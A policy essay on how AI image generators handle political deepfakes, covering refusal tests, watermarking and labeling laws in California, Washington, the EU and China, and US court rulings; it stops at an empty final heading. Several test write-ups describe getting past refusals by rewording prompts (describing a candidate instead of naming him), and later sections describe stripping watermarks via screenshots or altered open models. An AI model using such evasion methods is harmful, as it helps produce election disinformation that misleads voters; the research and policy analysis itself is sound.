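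The measure covers a small part of political media. It applies to a picture of ballots in a dumpster or of a polling station with a false "closed" sign. A still from the hospital speech and the waiting-room picture fall outside it because neither shows election interference or anything that would keep people from voting. For those, OpenAI relies on its general rules about likenesses, deception and scaled campaign messaging. The announcement also deals only with images, so it doesn't cover a cloned voice telling people to stay at home.

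Stylisation is looser than ChatGPT's practice in 2024 but stricter than its practice earlier in 2026. Michigan Public (2024) reported that in August 2024 ChatGPT Plus refused to draw someone stuffing a ballot drop box, replying that it couldn't depict election fraud. In the spring of 2026, it occasionally produced realistic fakes of this kind. When the Brennan Center repeated its prompts in October, ChatGPT consistently answered those about election fraud with cartoons, although its slower, more deliberate version still refused outright to produce the Homeland Security memo.

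### What tests of the generators found

In February 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate ran 40 prompts about the US presidential election on Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and Stability AI's DreamStudio, for 160 runs. Half of the prompts described Biden or Trump in compromising situations, and half described election fraud or voter intimidation. The researchers tried each prompt as written, then reworded it up to five times, for example by describing Trump's build and hair instead of naming him. They counted a run as a failure if it produced a picture that at least two of three researchers found realistic and misleading.

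The tools failed in 41% of runs. Midjourney failed in 65%, although its guidelines already banned images meant to influence elections. ChatGPT Plus had the lowest rate, at 28%. It made no realistic picture from the original prompts, so all of its failures came from reworded prompts. These rates don't measure how often a tool refused. DreamStudio rarely refused, and its rate of 35% was fairly low only because many of its pictures contained obvious errors.

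Refusals worked much better for candidates than for voting. ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator blocked every picture of a candidate, but they failed in 55% and 75% of the runs about voting. A filter can recognise a famous name more easily than a false story about an unnamed person and ballots. The same group also found that at least six popular voice-cloning tools could produce convincing election disinformation in politicians' voices, according to TAG24's *AI tool creates deceptive Biden and Trump images*.

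Greene and colleagues used more ordinary prompts and repeated them over time. They took 200 headlines, most of them real, that reputable and unreliable news sites had published about eight American politicians. They had a language model turn each headline into a request for a photograph and then reword that request, which gave 400 prompts. Every week for 18 weeks, from August to November 2024, they sent all 400 to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI, a smaller art-focused service.

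OpenAI blocked 17% of the 7,200 requests it received, Stability AI 15% and StarryAI none. OpenAI blocked roughly the same share each week and removed the names from nearly all the requests it didn't block, so its service was of little use for political deepfakes. Stability AI, by contrast, let almost everything through until late October, when its blocking rate jumped to about 64%. During that period it blocked 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets, but only 31.5% of those about the other politicians.

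Individual decisions were inconsistent. Only three prompts failed on the same service in all 18 weeks. One asked OpenAI's service for a photograph of Kamala Harris staging a coup against Biden. If OpenAI blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the reworded version only 25% of the time, compared with 96% for Stability AI. A user whom OpenAI refused could therefore often succeed by changing a few words, though the picture would probably show an unnamed politician. The study did not assess which prompts deserved a refusal, so its blocking rates don't measure how much harmful material got through or how many legitimate requests failed.

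By October 2025 several companies had loosened their restrictions on public figures. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology executives and other well-known people at a protest. CJR's *Cuomo Deepfaked Himself. You Can Too* (2025) reports that Grok allowed all fifteen and Meta AI allowed all but Taylor Swift. ChatGPT allowed about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and every candidate for mayor of New York. Gemini had been among the strictest tools, but after a new release that month it produced realistic images of Trump, Biden and others. OpenAI's Sora app showed only people who had opted in. Attending a protest is neither illegal nor shameful, so the test measured whether a tool would depict real people at all, not whether it would help defame them.

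The 2026 tests gave mixed results. All six image generators that the Brennan Center tried in the spring produced fake election material. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reports that the centre repeated the prompts in October and found real safety improvements only at OpenAI. Meta AI made a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and no longer carried a visible watermark, although the invisible one remained, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026).

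In a different test that month, OpenAI's new image generator produced images conveying false claims about midterm candidates in 80% of cases, according to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026). This is compatible with the Brennan Center's finding, because the Brennan Center praised ChatGPT's handling of election-fraud scenes, while NewsGuard asked about candidates, whom the stylisation rule doesn't cover. In December, NewsGuard reported in *Le nouveau générateur d’images de ChatGPT produit volontiers de fausses unes* (2026) that the generator readily made fake front pages of real newspapers with false stories about European leaders.

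OpenAI now seems less likely to refuse a campaign that wants a fake picture of its opponent than it was in 2024, when ChatGPT Plus blocked every candidate picture. It also seems more likely to refuse requests for fake evidence of ballot fraud, as ChatGPT Plus failed to block more than half of the voting prompts in 2024. The tests used different prompts and standards, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

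### How many lawful requests a filter refuses

Requests for political media that legally requires disclosure are probably a small share of what people ask about politicians, so a filter that catches most of them can still refuse mainly requests that no disclosure law covers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users send 1,000,000 prompts naming politicians and that 1% of them, or 10,000, ask for media that requires disclosure. A filter that catches 90% of these and wrongly blocks 5% of the rest would refuse 9,000 requests that the law covers and 49,500 that it doesn't. About 85% of its 58,500 refusals would therefore block requests that no disclosure law covers.

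The result depends heavily on the error rate and on how common covered requests are. The numbers in the table are also invented, with the total held at 1,000,000 prompts and the filter's catch rate at 90%.

| Covered share of prompts | Share of other prompts wrongly blocked | Covered requests refused | Other requests refused | Share of refusals not covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 9,000 | 49,500 | 85% |
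| 1% | 0.5% | 9,000 | 4,950 | 35% |
| 10% | 5% | 90,000 | 45,000 | 33% |

The last row supports refusing only near elections. If covered requests make up a larger share of political prompts in the final weeks, a smaller share of the filter's refusals will be mistakes. The second row shows what a provider could gain by refusing a narrower category of requests, such as those for realistic pictures of candidates committing crimes, if the filter makes fewer mistakes on that category.

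Retries make the filter less effective than the table suggests. If users can reword a refused prompt and the filter judges each version independently, a covered request has about a 27% chance of getting through within three attempts, not 10%. Real filters don't judge each version independently, but the 25% agreement that Greene and colleagues measured at OpenAI suggests that rewording can help a lot. People who badly want the picture are the most likely to keep trying, while a teacher preparing a lesson on elections may give up.

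Refusing a covered request doesn't always prevent a violation, either, because some users would have added the label. Some requests that aren't covered are still harmful, such as those for deceptive clips in states without a disclosure law, and a provider may have good reason to refuse them anyway. In the first row, the filter refuses 5.5 other requests for each covered one. Whether that is justified depends on how much harm the covered media would do. Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, ten days before the vote, that the electoral effect of such ads was yet to be seen. Wrongly flagging a request does less harm if the user gets an illustration instead of a refusal, as with OpenAI's stylised images.

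### Objections and replies

Mistaken refusals hurt satirists first. Much AI-generated political imagery is not meant to fool anyone. Fortune (2024) reported that voters in the 2024 campaign were mostly seeing absurdities, such as Trump riding a cat with an assault rifle. Candidates also use AI openly. Andrew Cuomo's 2025 advertisement for mayor of New York showed him driving a subway train and washing skyscraper windows, and CJR wrote that regular internet users would immediately recognise the scenes as AI. A strict block on politicians' names would have prevented all of this.

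Defenders of refusal can answer that illustration leaves room for most satire, and that a provider can let people consent to their own depiction, as Sora did. Under that policy, Cuomo could have made his advertisement, but the consultant could not have made the hospital clip. This answer works well for candidates who appear in their own ads, but less well for parody that depends on a realistic likeness of an unwilling politician. Many disclosure laws exempt such parody. Refusing it is a real loss, and a provider that wants to avoid that loss has to rely on its filter to predict whether viewers will get the joke.

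A more damaging objection is that users will go elsewhere. When Holz announced Midjourney's own block in 2024, he warned that determined people would find alternatives that "will work better than our systems", as O'Brien reported. Laxer tools were easy to find. In a 2024 test with 20 prompts based on false news stories, NewsGuard got misleading images from OpenAI's DALL-E in 10% of cases, from Midjourney in 45% and from Grok in 80%. If the laxer tool also adds no hidden mark, the refusal makes the clip harder to trace.

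Greene and colleagues reply that most misleading political content on social media comes from ordinary users, who lack the skill or hardware to run an open model. They add that even Russian and Iranian operators have used OpenAI's tools. OpenAI reported another Iranian case in October 2026, saying it had stopped operatives who used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 fabricated news stories. Inconvenience evidently stops some people from switching to other models. But the reply is less convincing when the alternative is Grok, which requires no technical skill, than when it is an open model, and a paid consultant has more reason to switch than a casual user. One company's refusal will therefore reduce casual misuse more than professional misuse, unless its main competitors refuse the same things.

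Refusal may also favour rich campaigns over poor ones. A well-funded candidate can hire actors and a film crew for the waiting-room scene and needs no AI disclosure. A candidate for county office may have only an image generator. This is a serious objection to Midjourney's ban on all campaign use, and to OpenAI's rule to the extent that it covers finished advertisements. The objection is much weaker against a refusal limited to fabricated words and acts of real people. The poorer candidate could still generate the waiting room. Both candidates would lose the fake speech by an opponent, but neither has a strong claim to it.

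## The case for labels added by the generator

Supporters of this approach want the generator to add the disclosure before the user receives the file, ideally without first determining whether any law requires one. If a provider refuses to make a campaign's picture of a waiting room, the campaign may get it from another provider that doesn't label its output. If the first provider makes the picture and labels it, the campaign has less reason to go elsewhere, and the file carries the disclosure when it is shared.

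The best argument for labels added by the generator is that the provider knows for certain that the pictures were generated, which is the fact that needs disclosing. An advertisement can pass from a consultant to an editor, a media buyer and a television station, and by then nobody handling it may know where its pictures came from. The provider's own system made them and can record their origin as it does so. Marking every file also requires no judgement about its content, unlike a filter that refuses deceptive political scenes, which has to judge each scene and will sometimes be wrong.

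Signing a file's metadata or adding a watermark also takes little computation compared with generating a video. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote California's AI Transparency Act, argued this year that current provenance standards cost little to implement compared with developing a model, according to *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the California Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of his bill to amend the act. The comparison applies better to OpenAI than to a hobbyist who spends almost nothing adapting a free model, but free software for signing files also exists.

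Labeling by default also helps people who have never heard of the disclosure laws. A volunteer designing a flyer for a county candidate probably doesn't know that her state requires a notice in the last 90 days before an election. The Wesleyan Media Project's count of undisclosed AI ads doesn't distinguish campaigns that didn't know the rules from those that chose not to disclose, but a default label would help in both cases. A campaign can break a disclosure law by doing nothing and then plead oversight. If the file came with a label, someone would have to crop it out or paint over it to avoid disclosing, and a plaintiff who must prove knowledge or malice could use that as evidence.

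### Four designs

A provider can put a visible label on everything it generates, as OpenAI did with Sora's videos. The consultant who wants to comply and the volunteer who knows nothing about the law both receive the hospital clip already labeled. A consultant who wants to hide the clip's origin has to edit it, which may take only a few minutes. The drawback is that shopkeepers and film-makers get the label too, and many will learn to remove it for innocent reasons. The more people do so, the less a missing label suggests an intent to deceive.

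A **visible label on political media only** would spare those users, but the provider would have to recognise what is political. A request for a crowded hospital waiting room need not mention a candidate, a party or an election. A cooperative campaign could declare its purpose and get the label, but any campaign could avoid the label by leaving its purpose out. None of the providers compared earlier has adopted this design. The closest example is OpenAI's cartoon-like illustrations of election interference, which change the look of certain political scenes but not of other pictures.

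A label that users can switch on saves a little editing for a campaign that already knows it needs a notice. A consultant who doesn't want to comply will leave it off. A volunteer who doesn't know about the requirement gets no more help than she would from an ordinary image editor, unless the provider asks her at download whether the picture is for a political advertisement.

A generator can put a **hidden mark with no visible label** in every file, and users have little reason to object to it. But as Ball (2026) points out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. A fact-checker, platform or regulator can learn something from it if it is still there. An uncooperative user who posts the original file leaves the mark in place, but posting a screenshot removes the metadata and perhaps the watermark.

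| Design | If the user cooperates | If the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label on everything | Viewers see a notice, though perhaps not the one the statute prescribes | The user has to crop or edit the label out |
| Visible label on political media only | Viewers see a notice if the provider recognises the media as political | The user hides the purpose and gets a clean file |
| Label the user may switch on | Viewers see a notice if the user knows to ask for one | The user leaves it off |
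| Hidden mark, no visible label | Viewers see a notice only if the user, or a platform that reads the mark, adds one | The file stays traceable unless the user strips the mark |

A visible label on everything helps voters most when the user is merely careless. A hidden mark is more useful against a determined user, because a watermark spread across a picture can survive when the caption is cropped out. A provider can use both, as OpenAI did with Sora. Most lawmakers who have imposed duties on providers have required only the hidden mark.

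### California's act and its first amendment

The California Legislature's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), which took effect on 2 August 2026, required large providers to offer an optional visible label and embed a hidden mark. The label had to identify the content as AI-generated, be clear and conspicuous, and be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as technically feasible. The hidden mark had to be equally durable and name the provider and the system. Providers could put the required details in the mark itself or on a permanent web page linked from the mark.

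The free detection tool that the act requires only has to recognise its own provider's output. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), an analysis of the original bill, accepted that general AI detectors are often unreliable but expected these narrower tools to do better. A provider knows exactly what marks it adds. It can also keep a record of everything its system makes, perhaps as a cryptographic hash (a short code computed from each file), and check uploads against that record.

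The analysis gave no explicit reason for leaving the visible label to the user, but the plan it described makes the choice understandable. Generators would mark artificial media, cameras would mark real recordings, and large platforms would read the marks and display them prominently. Voters would see the notice on the platform, so the picture itself would not need one. The analysis called the hidden mark "more important by far".

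The platforms' part of the plan does not start until 1 January 2027. Social networks, search engines and similar services with more than two million monthly users must then detect marks that follow widely adopted standards, tell users when reliable origin data is available, and let them inspect it. They also may not knowingly strip such data where keeping it is technically feasible. The 2026 midterms took place after generators had to mark their output but before platforms had to show the marks. Even when both duties apply, a voter who sees the waiting-room picture on a printed flyer or on television won't see a platform's notice with it.

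California has since dropped the optional label. The governor signed SB 1000, Becker's amending bill, on 30 September, and it took effect immediately. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the bill keeps the hidden mark but repeals the duty to offer a visible one. That duty had lasted about two months. The act therefore no longer required providers to offer a visible label during the thirty days before the November election, when AB 502's restrictions on campaign deepfakes applied.

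The Senate analysis reports concerns that people could easily fake visible labels and that the labels could confuse users. Becker added that viewers might assume unlabelled media was authentic and labelled media was suspect, whether or not this was true. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, cited reports that offenders label real child abuse images as AI-generated in the hope that police will look elsewhere. TechNet, a technology industry association, welcomed the end of "unfeasible manifest labeling requirements", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026).

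The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), an advocacy group, supported much of the bill but objected to this repeal. It argued that visible labels are the most accessible way for people to learn where content came from, and that in the vast majority of cases their usefulness outweighs the risk of misleading the public.

CITED's argument about faking is stronger. Anyone can type "AI-generated" across a real photograph with ordinary software, so removing the visible-label option from generators does little to prevent fake labels. TechNet's word "unfeasible" is also hard to accept for the option itself, since OpenAI provides it through a sentence in the prompt. Making a visible label extraordinarily difficult to remove, however, may well be impractical. Becker's concern about unlabelled media is more serious, but it applies equally to the visible notices that California's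 election laws require from publishers, and the governor had signed a new version of one of those laws eleven days earlier. The two decisions are consistent only if the person who knows how the media will be used should be responsible for the visible label.

That leaves the user to make every decision about what voters see, including whether to add a notice and what its wording, size, duration and language should be. Providers may still offer a label voluntarily, but the consultant can no longer count on every large generator available in California to offer one.

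### What else SB 1000 changed

SB 1000 removes the million-user threshold, so the act now covers any generator that is publicly accessible in California. According to the Senate analysis, the change is meant to reach people who download and modify open-source systems. A provider may now rely on another company's verification tool instead of building its own, which makes the duty easier for small developers to meet. The hidden mark must also work with widely recognised industry standards, because platforms only have to read marks that follow those standards.

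The mark must now indicate whether the system created the content or altered it. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing and colour adjustment don't count, so a campaign that only uses an AI tool to brighten a real photograph of its candidate shouldn't have the file marked as AI-altered. Systems designed mainly as assistive technology are exempt until 2029. Disability Rights California had pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS use AI voices in place of natural speech, including in public debate. If a candidate has lost the ability to speak, an AI label could misrepresent their own words as synthetic and reveal their disability.

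*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists another measure signed that day, which prohibits "the deletion of a digital watermark". If the prohibition covers campaigns as well as platforms, a consultant who removes the watermark from the hospital clip could break the law even where no election statute requires a label.

Washington State has passed a similar but weaker law. A Senate committee removed the definition of a visible label and the detection tool from the bill, according to the Washington State Senate's *Senate Bill Report*, though CITED later presented it as a model that kept the visible option. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute House Bill 1170* (2026) requires only hidden data about a file's origin. The requirement starts on 1 February 2027 and applies only to providers with more than a million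 monthly users. The law also exempts business-to-business uses and sales. If a consulting firm generates the hospital clip through a business account, Washington law may therefore not require anyone to mark the file.

### Article 50(2) and the European code

In the EU, Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers to mark their systems' output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible. The consultant still has to add a visible label to the clip under Article 50(4), even if the provider has marked it perfectly.

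The duty began on 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market had until 2 December. Ball noted in October that this extension covered most of the chatbots and image generators people had used over the summer. The extension has now ended, as Jarovsky (2026) reported on the day in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

The Commission's voluntary code of June 2026 turns those four adjectives into practical steps. IPTC (2026) describes the main ones for providers:

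- Signatories record in the metadata whether AI generated or manipulated the content, and sign that record so that tampering is detectable. IPTC believes only C2PA currently meets this description.
- They also add an invisible watermark. Keeping fingerprints or logs of the output is optional.
- If a user uploads marked media for the system to transform, signatories keep the existing metadata marks where technically feasible. Their terms must forbid users to strip marks intentionally.
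- They give the public a free way to detect their marks. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their detectors work together, so that a fact-checker no longer has to try each company's tool in turn.

In the Brennan Center's test, Gemini restored the mail ballots to a picture that Runway had altered. Under the code's rule on uploads, Google should preserve any standard metadata that Runway had attached, so that the file's history would show that both companies' systems had been used.

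The European and Californian rules resemble each other partly by design. Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of the group that drafted the providers' part of the code, who called California's act "instrumental" to their work. (The statute gives the effective date as 2 August.) The code asks for both signed metadata and a watermark, while the Californian act leaves the technique open.

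The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the code's section for providers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic. As of September, xAI, Midjourney, Adobe, ElevenLabs and Runway were not on the list, which remains open. Adobe's absence is surprising because its enterprise tools already attach C2PA metadata to everything they generate. A company that hasn't signed still has to mark its output. According to the European Commission, it must also show national authorities that its own methods are adequate, while signatories can rely on the code to demonstrate compliance.

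On 20 July the Commission also approved the text of its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret Article 50. The guidelines were to apply only after formal adoption, once translators had finished all the language versions, but the legal duty did not depend on their adoption.

### China's visible default

China goes further and requires providers to add a visible label as well as a hidden one. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued the Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content in March 2025, and the rules have applied since 1 September 2025. They cover services such as voice imitation, face swapping and realistic image generation. The provider must add a notice that people can see or hear, and must record in the file's metadata that the content is synthetic, along with the provider's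 identity and a reference number. If users can download the file, their copy must also carry the visible notice.

The rules are not specific to elections, but they offer a useful way to handle unwanted labels. If a user asks for a copy without the visible notice, the provider may supply it after making clear in the user agreement that the user is now responsible for labelling. The provider must also keep a log of the request for at least six months. In the case of the hospital clip, the careless consultant's copy would carry a label, and the provider would have a record that the careful consultant asked for a copy without one. That consultant could no longer claim that nobody had mentioned a duty to label, although people often accept user agreements without reading them.

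Chinese platforms must check the metadata of what users upload and add their own notice. They describe the content as synthetic if the metadata shows that it is, possibly synthetic if there is no such metadata but the user declares it to be AI-generated, and suspected synthetic if they only detect traces of generation. Users must also declare any AI-generated content they post. Because publisher, platform and provider share the duty, a voter-facing notice doesn't depend entirely on any one of them.

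### Whether the provider's label satisfies election law

A generic label often fails to satisfy an election statute. California's AB 502 and AB 2355 each require a different sentence, and a small "AI-generated" logo matches neither. The notice that China requires at the start of a video wouldn't satisfy AB 502 either if it then disappeared. In Maryland and Brazil, the hospital clip is unlawful even with a label.

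Other requirements are easier for a provider to meet. Brazil requires campaigns to name the technology they used, and a visible mark with the product's name could help them do that. The hidden mark that California requires already conveys everything Colorado requires in a file's metadata except the disclosure statement. States that require only a clear notice might accept a provider's label if it were large enough.

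Providers could also offer the statutory sentences as templates, formatted correctly for images, video and audio. A campaign would then not have to work out what 4 percent of the display's height means for a vertical video. The user would still have to choose the right template, or the provider would have to work out which law applies.

In the meantime, a built-in label may mislead some of the people it is meant to help, those who don't know the law. A consultant who sees a notice on the clip may assume that the provider has dealt with the law and leave out the statement the state requires. A short warning at download that the label may not satisfy election law would reduce this risk and be easy to add.

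### False assurance for viewers

Viewers who come to expect labels on AI-generated media may also trust a picture simply because it has none, even though someone may have cropped the label out or used a tool that never added one. Similarly, if OpenAI's detection tool finds nothing in the hospital clip, the clip may still have come from Midjourney. Until the European detectors work together, a fact-checker has to check each provider's tool separately.

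Marks can also discredit real recordings. The 2024 and 2026 Assembly analyses both describe someone feeding an authentic video into a generator and getting it back unchanged except for a watermark. A politician caught on a genuine recording could circulate the marked copy as proof that the recording was fake. Since SB 1000, the mark should indicate whether the system created the content or altered it. This would help an investigator who inspects the data, but it would help much less if a platform showed only a badge reading "AI".

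These problems are more a reason to word marks carefully than to abandon them. The provider can support the claim "Made or edited with this tool" but not "Fake", because it knows the file's origin but often doesn't know whether what the file shows is true, such as whether the speech in a video took place.

### Models that run without marks

Users who run an open-weight model on their own computers are the hardest to reach. They can alter the software so that it adds no mark, and the developer will probably never find out. The 2024 Assembly analysis acknowledged that a mark nobody can remove is incompatible with software that anyone may change, so the legislature relied on licences instead.

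SB 1000 has revised that approach. A provider that knows an identifiable licensee has disabled the mark must either end the licensee's authorisation or notify it of the violation within 72 hours. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it, and must report which it did. If the licensee doesn't comply, the provider reports it to the state's attorney general. But the provider has no duty to monitor licensees, and someone who downloaded the weights anonymously isn't identifiable. The act also doesn't appear to treat a consultant who runs an altered model privately as a provider, because the consultant offers no publicly accessible system.

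Starting in January, download sites will be banned from knowingly offering generators that don't mark their output. This may have more effect, because the easiest copy to find should then be one that adds the marks. People who want a version that doesn't will have to modify it themselves or look elsewhere. Many will be able to, but the default can still be worthwhile for everyone else.

Labels also give users less reason to turn to such models than refusals do. A campaign that gets its waiting-room picture with an invisible mark has almost no reason to switch unless it intends to deceive people about the picture's origin. A prominent visible label on every file would drive away more users than a hidden mark, but fewer than a refusal would.

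## The case for leaving disclosure to the user

A provider can also make the media as requested, add no visible label, and rely on whoever publishes it to obey the law. California and the EU still require the provider to add a hidden mark. If it puts a watermark in the hospital clip but no notice on the screen, it has met its own duties in both places, and the consultant is responsible for the visible notice.

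### Why the duty might belong to the publisher alone

A campaign consultant may not decide where, when or why to run a generated clip until after it exists. Suppose the consultant generates a speech in June so that the candidate can practise answering it in a mock debate. Disclosure laws don't apply if the clip is used only for rehearsal. If the campaign later puts ten seconds of it in an October advertisement, many states require a notice and a few forbid the advertisement altogether, although the original request hasn't changed. A provider that refuses or labels the clip in June has to guess how it will be used, whereas a law that regulates publication applies once the use is known.

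We don't generally expect the makers of ordinary editing software to enforce election law. A skilled editor could fake a photograph of an opponent without AI, and California's AB 502 would cover that picture too, but it doesn't require the software company to check what its customers do. Hawaii's Act 191, a 2024 deepfake law that a federal judge later struck down, explicitly exempted "a developer or provider of any technology used in the creation" of deceptive media, as quoted by the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii in *Babylon Bee v. Lopez* (2026). Internet, cloud and streaming services lost their exemption if they knew the content was deceptive and intended to deceive a resident, but the wording of that exception did not mention developers.

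The comparison with editing software is only partly convincing. A hosted video model receives the consultant's instructions in plain words and generates the video itself, so its provider is far more likely to have a chance to notice a fabricated speech than a company that sells editing software. But the provider can't tell from a clip's content what the user will do with it, and most disclosure duties depend on that.

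Refusals and automatic labels also burden lawful speech. Dawn O'Brien, a plaintiff in the Hawaii case, wanted to post AI-made pictures in which Governor Josh Green holds up signs announcing the end of free speech and a labelling rule for parody. She said she would stay silent rather than add a disclaimer. A generator that blocked the governor's name or put a notice across the sign would spoil her joke as much as the statute did, and she could not challenge the company's decision under the First Amendment. She could avoid a company's rule, unlike a state law, by switching tools, but that wouldn't help much if every large provider adopted the same rule.

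A provider's rule can also favour one party unintentionally. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) reports that 80 percent of the AI advertisements identified by early September came from Republican candidates or groups supporting them, and 11 percent from pro-Democratic sponsors. A provider that refused to make any of them would have stopped about seven pro-Republican advertisements for every pro-Democratic one. A provider could reasonably prefer to leave a decision with that effect to legislatures and courts.

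Free-expression groups have made related arguments, mainly in court. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) and the technology policy group TechFreedom supported the challengers to a California law in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression and TechFreedom* (2026). The Liberty Justice Center, a litigation group, called the same law an attempt to mandate censorship in *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real* (2026). These groups are arguing about what a state may compel, not how a company should run its image model. The satirists in these cases go further than the position described here, because they also want to remove the user's duty to disclose. If they succeed everywhere, leaving disclosure to the user will make it voluntary.

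### What the judge decided about California's laws

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political videos as "Mr Reagan", published a mock campaign advertisement in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Governor Gavin Newsom denounced it, and in September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2839, which applied to people who distribute them, and AB 2655, which applied to large online platforms. Kohls's lawyers sued within minutes, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), and The Babylon Bee, X Corp. and others later brought challenges.

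In August 2025, John Mendez, a federal trial judge in California, ruled against AB 2839 in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025). He found that the law restricted political speech because of its subject, viewpoint and speaker. It penalised a fake that was likely to harm a candidate but not one that made her look good. Such a law has to survive strict scrutiny, which means the state must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Mendez accepted that the state had a compelling interest, citing the 2024 robocalls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told New Hampshire voters to stay away from the polls. But he found that the law was not the least restrictive means of serving that interest.

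California argued that satire was safe because a parody does not pretend to be an authentic record. Mendez disagreed because ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' videos for real ones, and the state had said earlier that a voter might believe the Harris video. When he asked the state's lawyer whether that video broke the law, the lawyer took no position. Mendez treated this as a sign that the law was unconstitutionally vague. A provider trying to enforce AB 2839 through a filter would have had to decide whether videos like that one broke the law.

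The law exempted satire that carried a notice saying it had been manipulated "for purposes of satire or parody". Mendez held that requiring this notice was compelled speech and also subject to strict scrutiny. The notice had to be so large that it would often have filled the screen. He wrote that a compulsory disclaimer "would kill the joke", and he rejected the state's comparison with campaign finance disclosure, where courts apply a more lenient test.

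Mendez pointed to less restrictive means, including existing defamation, privacy and copyright laws that already give people a remedy. California could also have limited AB 2839 to falsehoods about when and how to vote, or to those that actually intimidate or obstruct voters, and it could have allowed only harmed candidates to sue. He also mentioned public education and fact-checking. The state's expert had testified that deepfakes stick in the memory and spread too fast for a government to answer them. The plaintiffs' expert replied that X's user-written Community Notes and the chatbot Grok were already working at scale. Mendez found no substantial evidence that these alternatives would fail.

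The judge left open whether a state may require labels on all deceptive election media. California asked him to save the satire exemption by deleting the rule on font size. He refused, partly because the remaining law would have required labels from satirists but not from people who set out to deceive. A general labelling rule would avoid that objection but would still face strict scrutiny. The Los Angeles Times' *Judge blocks California law that targeted deepfake campaign ads* (2024), on an earlier ruling in the case, similarly quotes an observer named Weissman as saying that 20 states shared the basic approach of requiring labels, but that California's law had several unusual features, including the size of its label, that might have influenced the judge.

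The final order was also narrow, barring the state from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs but not against anyone else. California has since replaced the provision with AB 502, which answers several of Mendez's criticisms. Strangers can no longer sue, plaintiffs must prove malice, the required label is smaller, and satire needs no label if a reasonable person would recognise it as satire. But AB 502 still singles out speech about elections, so a challenger would again ask for strict scrutiny.

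### X Corp.'s challenge to the platform law

AB 2655 was closer to a rule for technology companies. According to the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026), it required platforms with at least a million Californian users to give people a way to report deceptive election media, respond within 36 hours, and remove or label whatever met the definition. According to Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, Mendez struck it down without deciding the free-speech arguments. He relied on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the federal law that protects online services from liability for what their users post.

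California appealed, arguing that AB 2655 did not treat platforms as publishers because it left them no choice about what to remove or label. X replied that Section 230 exists to stop states from taking that choice away. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that the video site Rumble and The Babylon Bee also asked the appeals court to keep the law blocked.

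An AI provider could not easily use X's defence. In the precedent X relies on most, the protection covers content that other people generated entirely. A company whose model drew the opponent's face and synthesised the voice would struggle to argue that it had no part in generating the clip.

The dispute shows how many people compulsory screening could involve. Mendez found that at least 866 people would count as candidates under AB 2655 in the 2026 cycle, and that it might also cover several hundred thousand elected officials nationwide.

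### What the judge decided about Hawaii's Act 191

Act 191 resembled an ordinary disclosure statute more than AB 2839 did. It had no special rule for satire. Any deceptive depiction of a person in an election advertisement was lawful if it carried the required disclaimer, and anyone who left the disclaimer out risked criminal penalties and lawsuits. On 30 January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park permanently barred the state from enforcing the act.

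Hawaii, like California, argued that reasonable viewers would not take satire literally. Park answered that people had mistaken The Babylon Bee's stories for news and that fact-checkers had investigated them. The Act's text had no exception for parody, and O'Brien's images of the governor looked remarkably like him.

Park treated the disclaimer as compelled speech even though it was only a condition of an exemption. She wrote that it would change the content and intended effect of the message, and she quoted Mendez's line about killing the joke. Act 191 also had the feature that Weissman had called unusual, since it required a video's disclaimer to be in lettering at least as large as the largest text on screen. Park's reasoning did not depend on this size requirement, so a state that requires a smaller label could lose on the same grounds, although no other court has to follow her.

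Park found counter-speech a viable alternative, although the parties' experts disagreed about whether it works against deepfakes. The experts agreed that teaching people to recognise fakes helps. The state's expert objected mainly that education costs more than a ban, but Park held that this was not an acceptable reason to restrict speech. Hawaii already prohibited false information about the time, place or means of voting, and had conceded that much of what Act 191 covered was defamation anyway. These alternatives look weakest for a clip released on the last weekend before an election, a case that neither judge considered separately.

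Park also found the Act too broad. The state's lawyer admitted that it could apply to a private message seen by only one person. In *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, published by the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Calvert (2026) welcomed the decision as an important victory for satirical commentary.

### Why the rulings leave providers free to choose

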